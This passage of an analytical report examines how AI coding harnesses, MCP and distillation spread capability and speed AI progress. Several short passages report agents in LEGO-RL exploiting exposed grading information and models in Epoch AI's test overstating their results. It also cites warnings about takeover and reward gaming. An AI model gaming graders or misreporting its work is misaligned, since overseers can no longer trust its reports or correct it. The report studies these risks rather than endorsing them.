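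|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 11.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 22.5% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4% | 29.0% | 33.5% | 24.9% | 19.6% | 31.3% |

Trial and error improved all four models on τ²-bench, while imitation made three of them worse. The models therefore learned something from the live servers that they did not learn from the recorded examples. On BFCL, trial and error raised scores by 0.1 to 10.2 points. The largest gain, for Qwen3-4B, shrank to 3.8 points when a different model wrote the training tasks.

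The servers used MCP, but they were the team's own, and another standard could have done the same job.

*EVOMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from changing the training tasks as the model improves. In each of three rounds, the system looked for weaknesses in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and created tasks that targeted them. A stronger model then supplied solutions for the smaller one to imitate. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy for just as long on a fixed set of solutions.

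| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed tasks | Changing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 36.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% |
| MCPMark | 56.7% | 58.2% | 66.9% |
| MCP-Atlas | 61.0% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

However, the system found the model's weaknesses by running it on the same benchmark tasks the researchers used to score it. The training therefore targeted those tasks, and the gains on unfamiliar ones could be much smaller. Targeted training can still be useful to a company that wants an agent for a known set of jobs.

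Nanbeige LLM Lab's *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small general-purpose model whose developers combined several of these methods. They collected thousands of tool descriptions from MCP marketplaces and rebuilt many of the tools as local programs filled with real data. They kept the live MCP connection for services whose results change constantly, such as web search, and used another model to simulate responses from tools that were too hard to rebuild.

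The developers also collected coding runs from several harnesses, including Claude Code, so that the model would not depend on the conventions of any one harness. The final stage of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on an internal set of tool-use tasks from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. That stage also covered search, office work and coding, so training with the MCP tools may account for only part of the gain.

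The models trained in these studies are all fairly small, so their gains do not show that training on MCP servers has advanced the frontier. EvoMCP's 73.6% on MCP-Atlas, for instance, is below the 82.2% that Bandi and colleagues reported for the best model they tested. The results show that the method can improve a model's weights, and larger developers have the means to use it too.

### Learning from users' sessions

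A record of someone using Claude Code contains a real task, the model's actions and their results, and often the user's corrections, so it could be valuable for training. Anthropic has said it aims to use what it learns from Claude Code to improve future models. That could mean training on sessions, or it could just mean studying which features people use or where the model fails.

The studies above built their training tasks mainly from public code or had models write them. Of these, the Nanbeige project comes closest to using people's sessions. Its developers automatically collect recurring failures from training and "routine inference", the ordinary running of the model, and use them to search for software projects suitable for new tasks. Nanbeige LLM Lab does not specify whether routine inference includes customers' sessions.

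User sessions also lack the reliable reward that the training cycle needs. A user may accept a faulty repair or abandon a good one, and few sessions come with hidden tests. It may therefore be easier to use sessions to find out what a model does badly and then build tasks with automatic checks, as Nanbeige's developers do with failures.

Improvements from such training could reach users quickly. Poolside, which develops coding models, uses the same code base for research and for its products. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company can put a successful innovation into production by changing one setting, and it released its smaller model five weeks after training began.

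## What other developers gain

Training mainly benefits the developer that does it, but agent tools can also help its competitors. They can adopt a shared standard, copy a visible design, read leaked code, train on another model's outputs, or learn that customers will pay for a kind of product.

Spillover is the help that one developer's work gives others, counting only progress that would not have happened anyway. Suppose OpenAI released a coding agent in April because Anthropic had released one, and would otherwise have released it in July. The spillover would be three months of earlier access, not the whole product. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done, so any estimate depends on indirect evidence, such as which similar products already existed and how quickly competitors followed.

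### A shared standard

OpenAI began to adopt MCP four months after Anthropic released it. On 26 March 2025, its developer team announced in a post, reproduced by Willison (2025), that programmers could connect MCP servers to agents built with OpenAI's software. By 21 May, programmers could connect OpenAI's models to any remote MCP server with a few lines of code, according to OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025). In OpenAI's example, GPT-4.1 uses a shop's server to put a skin-care product in a customer's cart. OpenAI also joined MCP's steering committee.

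Google adopted MCP almost as fast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "a good protocol" and promised to support it (Neowin, *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*). On 20 May 2025, Pichai (2025, *Google I/O 2025*) announced that the programming interface for Google's Gemini models worked with MCP tools. In December, Google extended MCP support to its own services (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*). A day earlier, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) had announced that OpenAI and the payments company Block were contributing projects to it alongside Anthropic's MCP.

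An MCP server written for Claude can now also serve GPT and Gemini, and Claude can use the servers that Google and OpenAI's customers build. For the largest companies, this mostly speeds deployment, because they could have paid programmers to write the most important connections. A small developer probably gains more, since few services would write a connection just for a little-known model. MCP therefore helps developers who are behind catch up in the services their products can reach, but not in how well their models reason.

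Some of this would have happened without Anthropic. Google had its own open protocol for communication between agents, Agent2Agent, so it could probably have designed one for tools too. But two or three rival standards would have been less useful than one, and services might have waited to see which would win. The spillover from MCP is therefore the time and duplicated work that other developers saved by having a common standard early.

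### A design to copy

OpenAI released Codex CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, on 16 April 2025, 51 days after Anthropic launched Claude Code. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, wrote that it looked like an open-source version of Claude Code from OpenAI. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*, called it OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, announced Google's free, open-source agent on 25 June. All three products can read and write files and run commands in the terminal.

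The order of release suggests imitation but does not prove it. Claude Code was not the first coding agent for the terminal, and 51 days is a short time to build such a product from nothing. OpenAI may have started before it saw Claude Code. In that case, Claude Code affected at most the timing or some design details.

Copying the design also seems to have done little to raise frontier capability. METR later found no clear advantage for either Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses. The main effect was to give OpenAI's and Google's customers a convenient product sooner. Smaller developers gained a more lasting benefit when the two companies published their harness code, which others could then read and adapt. That benefit came directly from OpenAI and Google, though Claude Code may have prompted it.

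### Leaked code

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found Claude Code's previously unpublished source code in version 2.1.88 of the product. Anthropic had uploaded it to npm, a site for sharing software, along with the version that computers run. Within hours people had copied all of it to GitHub, where the copies gathered tens of thousands of stars and forks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

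Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files, but no model weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic had taken it down. Nolan pointed out that competitors could study how the harness works and improve their own products, or build open-source versions of it.

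How much other developers could gain from the harness depends on how closely it is fitted to Claude. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a harness tailored to one model is worth little to someone without that model, whereas one that works well with any model could improve many at once. They suggest that developers could limit the damage from a leak by making a harness depend on services that outsiders cannot use.

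Claude Code works with other companies' models, and people could find this out without the leaked code. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 64 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It ran them in Claude Code, Codex and a third harness called Pi. The costs are for rented hardware.

| Harness | Solved with Qwen3.8-27B | Cost | Solved with GLM-5.3-Flash | Cost |
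|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 | About $9 | 33 | $22.80 |
| Claude Code | 33 | $10.26 | 32 | $45 |
| Pi | 28 | $10.16 | 32 | $45 |

With GLM, Claude Code cost about $1.41 per solved task and Codex $0.69. (imec's summary gives half these amounts, apparently because it divides by all 64 tasks.) The agents had web access, and imec admits they were "naughty", so the scores may be too high. Even so, the similar results suggest that a competitor could get about as much from Codex's public code as from Claude Code's leaked code, and at a lower running cost.

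The leak therefore probably helped trailing developers a little and leading developers hardly at all. The stars and forks show that programmers were interested in the code, but not that it improved anyone's product. Competitors may still have learned useful details about features, internal systems or safeguards that these coding tests would not measure.

### Outputs used for training

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Those outputs may include tool calls as well as answers, so the student can learn to work as an agent. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help build a training set for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Another project had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several coding agents, then used them to train a smaller model to write such plans. Both examples come from a Reuters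 review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot focused on coding, tool use and other agent skills. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

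In a joint advisory that September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation, naming those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that MiniMax had improved its M2 model with material from Claude Code and several models, and that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it made development much faster and cheaper.

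China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not address the alleged use of middlemen to get around US companies' restrictions. The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory, as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

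The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is not illegal, and the NSA, CISA and FBI themselves accept it as a legitimate research technique, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Accounts also differ on how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

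The advisory is weak evidence on that question, and some of its dates are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so these models could have contributed at most to later versions. Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company supports limits on chip exports to China and used its findings to argue for them.

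The reported volumes are large enough to matter. If a coding task takes 30 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would be about 430,000 recorded tasks. The TOUCAN project improved small models' tool use with just over a quarter as many examples. MiniMax's model was presumably much stronger to begin with, so it may have gained less.

Distillation mainly helps trailing developers catch up. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to overtake it, though one that also practises on tasks the teacher writes or grades might do so in some areas.

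Only part of this spillover comes from agent tools. If Anthropic had released the same model without Claude Code, competitors could still have distilled it by collecting its outputs through the API and running the tool calls in their own harness. Claude Code makes it easier to produce complete, realistic records of coding work, but most of the skill in those records comes from the model.

### Proof that customers will pay

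Claude Code also showed competitors how large the market was. Willison (2025) writes in *Gemini CLI* that he had expected terminal agents to remain a niche interest, but was surprised by how many people reported spending hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code.

By March 2026, that success was influencing OpenAI's plans. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that the company must not be distracted by "side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* attributes Anthropic's strong position with businesses and programmers largely to Claude Code and the related product Cowork. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger for OpenAI's shift.

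Google formed a "Strike Team" to improve its coding models and close the gap with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin also wants this because he sees better coding as a step towards AI that can improve itself.

This kind of spillover could raise the frontier, because it leads companies already near it to put more effort into better models. Its effect is also especially hard to separate from what would have happened anyway. OpenAI had been selling coding agents for almost a year before Simo's speech, and Google had its own reasons to improve its models. Claude Code's success probably moved people and computing power into coding sooner, but some of those resources came from other AI projects, so total effort may have risen less than effort on coding.

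### Cheap models or large developers

If good harnesses are cheap and work with any model, they could let small developers compete with large ones. Results from imec give this some support. The imec team ran a workload for about $10 with Qwen in Claude Code and estimated that it would cost around $98 with Claude at Anthropic's prices, but did not report how many of the tasks Claude would solve. Automated searches have also produced harnesses that let small models do particular jobs at a fraction of the usual cost.

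Gundlach and colleagues, who found that some harnesses cut costs a hundredfold, consider this outcome possible but think harnesses are more likely to concentrate the market. They call their argument speculative.

Harnesses may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would increase the reward for spending heavily on training. The evidence is mixed. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard but lowered the older Opus 4.1's. In Fan and colleagues' study of coding agents, however, ready-made tools and planning helped the weaker models more.

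Gundlach and colleagues also expect harnesses to become more expensive to develop and run, as companies spend more computing power on improving them and combine several models on long tasks. Yet Meta-Harness, an automated search, could find a good harness in a few hours. The cost of such a search would exclude few companies, at least for narrow tasks.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that outsiders might be unable to match a model and harness trained together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, and only Anthropic has full access to Claude's weights. A new Claude model could even work worse in the products of independent harness makers. Gundlach and colleagues compare Anthropic's position to Apple's power to favour its own applications in its App Store.

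Other developers can already do some of this joint training. The LEGO-RL researchers improved an open Qwen model by training it inside Claude Code, and another team improved a small model and its harness at the same time. Claude also does not seem to depend on Claude Code so far, since Opus 5.5 solved about as many difficult coding tasks in two other harnesses. If large developers pull ahead, the cost of training a leading model is a more likely cause than the harness. But joint training could matter more for work that is harder to copy than repairing code.

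Improving a shared standard therefore has very different spillovers from training an advantage into a model. When Anthropic improves MCP, OpenAI, Google and small developers can all use the improvement, even if it makes no model more capable. The spillover is large unless they would soon have had something similar anyway. Training Claude to work better in Claude Code may raise the frontier, but competitors don't get the weights or the skill, so the direct spillover is close to zero.

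Distillation can reduce that difference. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Competitors can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs within a day, although training on them takes longer and transfers only part of the skill.

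## Whether faster deployment now speeds up later progress

A harness that speeds up AI progress today may speed it up less in the long run. Developers might have found the same improvements later anyway, and once they have made the easy ones, fewer remain for later. But a successful harness also earns money for larger models and can help researchers build them, which could speed up later progress.

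### A day gained and half a day returned

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that slower progress later would offset some of the time gained by speeding up AI now. Paul Christiano founded the research group whose evaluation team became METR, and he wrote to explain why that team should publish more about what AI agents can do. Critics feared that this information, which might include details of agent design that slightly improve on the best available, would attract investment and speed up AI. Christiano guessed that the benefits of publishing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding AI up, partly because he thought such a speed-up did less harm than people feared.

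In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano considered a case in which they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, even though agents mattered a great deal to overall performance. This would create an overhang, a stock of unused ability that a small further effort could release, which he compared to "dry tinder". As the incentives grew, investment would rise sharply and developers would rush to make the easy improvements. Spending more on agents early would bring some of those improvements forward and slow later progress.

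Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. AutoGPT, an early agent program, pursued a goal through separate steps that a person could read and judge. If better agents got more out of each model, developers could reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano expected weaker models connected by human-designed interfaces to be less likely to deceive their developers than one large model trained end to end on the final result of the whole task.

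He put rough numbers on the overhang argument. Speeding up AI by one day through better agents would, he guessed, give back 0.5 days later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. Researchers could then study dangerous failures directly, and governments seem to respond mainly to what AI systems can already do. If a day now is worth 1, then

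net value = (days returned × value of a later day) − 1

Christiano's central guesses are that half of each day lost now is regained later, and that a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, so the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. With the same value for a later day, the sum is −1 if no time is regained and +0.8 if 0.9 days are. The table also covers other values for a later day, and a case in which speeding up now also speeds up later progress.

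| Days returned | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Powerful AI can still arrive sooner overall when the value is positive. Even if 0.9 days come back, it arrives 0.1 days sooner. The trade is worthwhile in that case only because people regain most of the lost time when it is worth more.

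Faster deployment now is worthwhile only if it slows later progress enough to make up for the time lost. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, each day lost must return more than half a day later. That threshold falls as later days become more valuable, and Christiano expected the value of time for policy work to double several more times. But if no time is returned, the trade isn't worthwhile however valuable later days are, and if faster deployment also speeds up later progress, a higher value makes the loss worse.

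Christiano acknowledged in a footnote that the number could be negative. It must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings the future forward by exactly one day. He expected it to be above zero where investment was low, since those areas can easily expand later, and below zero where investment was already high. He put software above zero and computing hardware well below it.

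Christiano's figure of 0.5 depends on agents having been underfunded in 2023. They no longer are, since every major AI lab now offers a coding agent. By his reasoning, a day gained on coding agents in 2026 should have less effect on later progress than a day gained in 2023.

Christiano doubted that any one idea changed the pace of progress much. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that the model did better when it reasoned step by step. If competitors would soon have built something like Claude Code, its release saved less time than it seems to have. That makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its sign, because the time gained at first and the time given back later shrink together.

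Christiano tentatively guessed that better agent design did more good than harm, but he strongly discouraged people from working on it as a way to improve safety, since other researchers would do that work anyway. He thought the world would have been safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because further progress would then have been slow and expensive. By 2023, he thought speeding up AI in general was harmful on balance.

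### Readable steps or end-to-end training

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that agents would not stay readable. He wrote that AutoGPT did not really work and that splitting tasks into parts people could follow hardly improved results. He expected developers to make better agents by training models end to end on long, complicated tasks. Those models would plan more internally, their written reasoning would reflect that planning less faithfully, and the agents would be hard to audit.

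Christiano answered that models were mostly learning to imitate human steps and combine them. He expected reasoning in text and tool use to matter more and more, and guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference.

Habryka was largely right about the training, because developers now routinely apply reinforcement learning to whole tasks. In the LEGO-RL experiments, for instance, a model was rewarded only if the tests passed at the end, no matter how readable its steps were. Scores rose by 6 to 9 points, which is more than a marginal gain.

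This kind of training also encourages reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job. Christiano wrote in 2023 that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Yet some agents in LEGO-RL found shortcuts that exposed grading information. By November 2026, Christiano was warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in remarks at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He was concerned that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

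Christiano was right that text and tools would remain central. An agent in Claude Code still works through commands and file edits that a person can read. GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its reasoning. But a person can't tell from the actions alone why the model chose them, and some models' reasoning is private.

He was also right that a good harness can substitute for a larger model. On Kim and colleagues' legal cases, a better harness let a small model beat one six times its size when each had a single attempt. This makes AI safer only if developers settle for the smaller model, and competition gives them a strong reason to put their largest model in their best harness. The safety of agents therefore adds little to the case for speeding them up, which rests mainly on the overhang.

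### How much unused ability was left

In 2025, the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argued that models had a great deal of untapped ability, which people consistently underestimated. Its author had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture. When OpenAI released GPT-3, people did not know most of what it could do, and they found out over the following years through better prompts and harnesses. The post argued that companies were now racing to build the next model instead of learning to use the current one, so a model that had just reached a safety limit in testing might really be far beyond it.

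Several commenters disagreed, drawing much of their evidence from coding. One noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench in a minimal harness with only a command-line tool, compared with 74% in a fuller one. Another guessed that the overhang had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brought out much of the easily reached ability. Spending vastly more on running a model might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but would cost too much to be practical. A third commenter had watched models struggle with unfamiliar code and difficult bugs, and thought they lacked intelligence more than they lacked a better harness.

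The commenters saw more room for improvement in messier work. One expected far fewer mistakes on VendingBench, a simulated vending business, if someone put as much effort into it as Anthropic had put into Claude Code. That commenter quoted Anthropic's account of Claude running a small shop, where the company attributed many of the errors to a lack of tools and careful prompts.

One participant suggested testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people got the most out of them. This would be a good test, but an expensive one. Liu and Han ran nearly the reverse test in 2026 and found that a new model, Opus 5, did about as well on hard coding tasks in a year-old version of Claude Code as in a newer one. GPT-5.6 Sol's tripled score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't evidence of a large overhang either, because OpenAI's customers could already use the settings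 that produced it.

The easy gains from coding harnesses seem to have mostly run out by 2026. This fits Christiano's prediction that early investment would use them up, but it does not show that AI progress as a whole slowed as a result. If few easy gains remain, further work on coding harnesses can return little time, though work on agents that run a shop or an office might still return more.

### What the revenue pays for

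Overhang arguments assume that developers will not use the time they have gained to remove the next obstacle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made one in 2023 to defend moving quickly, arguing that if developers waited, spare computing hardware would accumulate and cause a sudden jump in progress later. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that Altman then rushed to build far more hardware. It also objects that safety research needs time to build on its own results, which growing powerful AI systems sooner does not provide.

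Claude Code could weaken the overhang argument in a similar way, by bringing in money for computing power. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $2.5 billion, and the whole company's at $14 billion. By 31 October, the company's figure had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If Claude Code had kept its February share of about 18%, it would bring in some $14 billion a year. That share may well have changed, so this is only a rough estimate.

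Claude Code may have helped Anthropic more than its own sales suggest. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic told investors that Claude Code "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). By contrast, business users who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average.

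Some of Claude Code's customers would have paid to use Claude through another company's coding tool. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* credits Claude Code with defining the era of coding agents, but adds that Anthropic's models were also improving rapidly at the time. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of Claude Code's revenue it would have lost if it had sold the same models without the harness.

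Anthropic spends much of its revenue on computing power. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Two quarters earlier, its computing costs were higher than its revenue.

Revenue also attracts a much larger amount of investment. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations produced $3.9 billion in cash, while two funding rounds raised $95 billion, about 24 times as much. Most of that is unspent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised over the company's history and $131 billion on hand. So far, Claude Code's sales have probably mattered less as a source of cash than as evidence to investors and suppliers that larger models will pay for themselves.

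Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it holds. At the end of October it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. EconoTimes reports that about half is due by the end of 2030. Tully examined $630 billion of these contracts and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. Even if sales of Claude Code fell next year, the company would still have to pay for most of this capacity.

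This spending matters to the calculation because Christiano put the value of faster hardware progress well below zero. Suppose a day gained on agents returns 0.5 days by using up easy gains, but the revenue pays for hardware that brings later AI forward by 0.3 days. That leaves 0.2 days returned, for a net value of 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6. The 0.3 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. But under Christiano's central guesses the trade exactly breaks even, so any speed-up of this kind would make it a loss.

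A shortage of chips limits how much the money can do. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because demand for computing was higher than it expected and it had to buy hardware at a premium. Another AI developer might otherwise have bought some of that hardware, so Anthropic's gain may have been partly that developer's loss. Christiano described the same limit in 2023. If AI companies bought every available chip, they would get an immediate boost, but the next boost would have to wait until manufacturers made more chips, and the one after that until they built new factories.

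But large orders give manufacturers a reason to build those factories. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it now plans to build its own data centres. Its purchase commitments alone reached about $314 billion by the end of September 2026, up from $55 billion nine months earlier. Higher revenue probably increases the total supply of chips over several years, though over a few months it may mostly move chips from one developer to another.

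### AI that helps to build AI

AI agents could also speed up the research that produces the next models, without waiting for new data centres. Mowshowitz thinks this is Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. According to Deutscher, Anthropic wrote in its filing that its models would soon be able to speed up AI development "dramatically". The company is considering whether to require human approval for some research tasks that its models now do automatically.

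Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and it measures who led the work, not how much faster the work went.

If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had continued at its old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

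Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

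Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI helped the company release models more often without making each year's improvement larger, or if the effect grew during the autumn. For now the October report is the better evidence, because it rests on an index that the company tracked over time.

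### More code and few more releases

Anthropic's figures for code are much larger than anyone's figures for research. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Such an increase would bring years of progress every month only if code were all that held research back. Two studies of ordinary programmers help to explain why research has not sped up as much.

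*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes do not seem to have been unusually bad. But the doubling may overstate the increase in finished work, because a pull request is an early stage of that work and developers with a target can split one change into two.

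Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so people were not using the software much more either.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes into writing code, and let AI make that part k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes

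1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. A rise of 180% in coding activity makes k equal to 2.8. If p is 36%, the project goes about 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Deciding what to build, reviewing the changes, testing them together and getting approval take up the other 64% of the time.

With the same p, even instant coding would make projects only 1.56 times as fast, and a 45-fold increase like Anthropic's would make them 1.54 times as fast. An AI laboratory divides its time differently and may also write extra code for experiments it would otherwise have skipped, so these figures are not an estimate for Anthropic. They show how a huge increase in code could produce only a modest increase in progress, which is roughly what Google DeepMind described.

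AI research requires both computing time for experiments and ideas worth testing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can come up with such ideas. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results show little about whether they could have invented it.

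Epoch AI's results come from one task, and AI without original ideas can still help a laboratory by carrying out people's ideas quickly. But the results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2026 could have replaced the researchers who design training methods. As AI takes over the other parts of the work, the time those researchers need would increasingly determine how fast the research progresses.

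Public release accounts for only part of any speed-up. Anthropic could have built Claude Code for its own engineers and never sold it. Selling it adds revenue, information about where the model fails, and help for researchers elsewhere. Meta-Harness, for example, used Claude Code to search for better harnesses.

Christiano foresaw in 2023 that AI would do much of the later research, but thought this would leave his sum unchanged. Suppose AI doubles the research done in a day. A later day is then worth 4 instead of 2, but the easy gains that developers had already used up would have taken only a quarter of that day instead of half. The sum is still zero: 0.25 × 4 − 1 = 0.

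That reasoning works if the research speed-up arrives on the same date whatever developers do now. If better agents today bring the speed-up forward, the number of days returned could fall below zero, and the high value of later days would then make the trade worse. At −0.25 days, the sum is −0.25 × 4 − 1 = −2. Google DeepMind's steady index and Epoch AI's test suggest that this feedback was still weak in the autumn of 2026. But the share of research at Anthropic that Claude led grew from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the feedback could become much stronger within the lifetime of the hardware contracts that Anthropic has signed.

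## How the two kinds of acceleration change risk

Faster research affects safety mainly by bringing new abilities sooner, while wider use of existing abilities adds risk by giving them more chances to go wrong.

### Exposure risks and capability risks

Suppose people run an agent a million times a day and one run in 100,000 ends in a serious failure, such as a deleted database. There would be 10 serious failures a day. If use grew tenfold and nothing else changed, there would be 100 a day.

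expected failures = number of runs × chance of failure per run

Harm that grows with use in this way is an exposure risk. A capability risk is a harm that requires an ability no available system has, such as being able to replace the rare specialists a new kind of weapon would need. Until some system has that ability, each run has zero chance of causing the harm, so ten million runs carry no more of this risk than one million.

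A harness can turn a capability risk into an exposure risk. Suppose a harmful job has 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It finishes the whole job about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8⁵⁰), too rarely to be much use. If a harness detects each failed step and has the model retry it once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). The model's weights are the same, but it now succeeds often enough that more users mean more harm. This example is generous to the harness because it assumes that every failed step is detected and that a second try is as likely to work as the first.

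A new tool can have the same effect immediately. A model that can't move money can't misdirect a payment, however many people use it. Once a company connects the model to a payment service, any run that involves a payment could go wrong.

Harnesses can also reduce exposure risk. If a release increases use tenfold but also adds checks on the agent's work that cut the serious failure rate to one in a million, the number of serious failures stays at 10 a day. The number of users alone therefore doesn't show how much risk a release has added.

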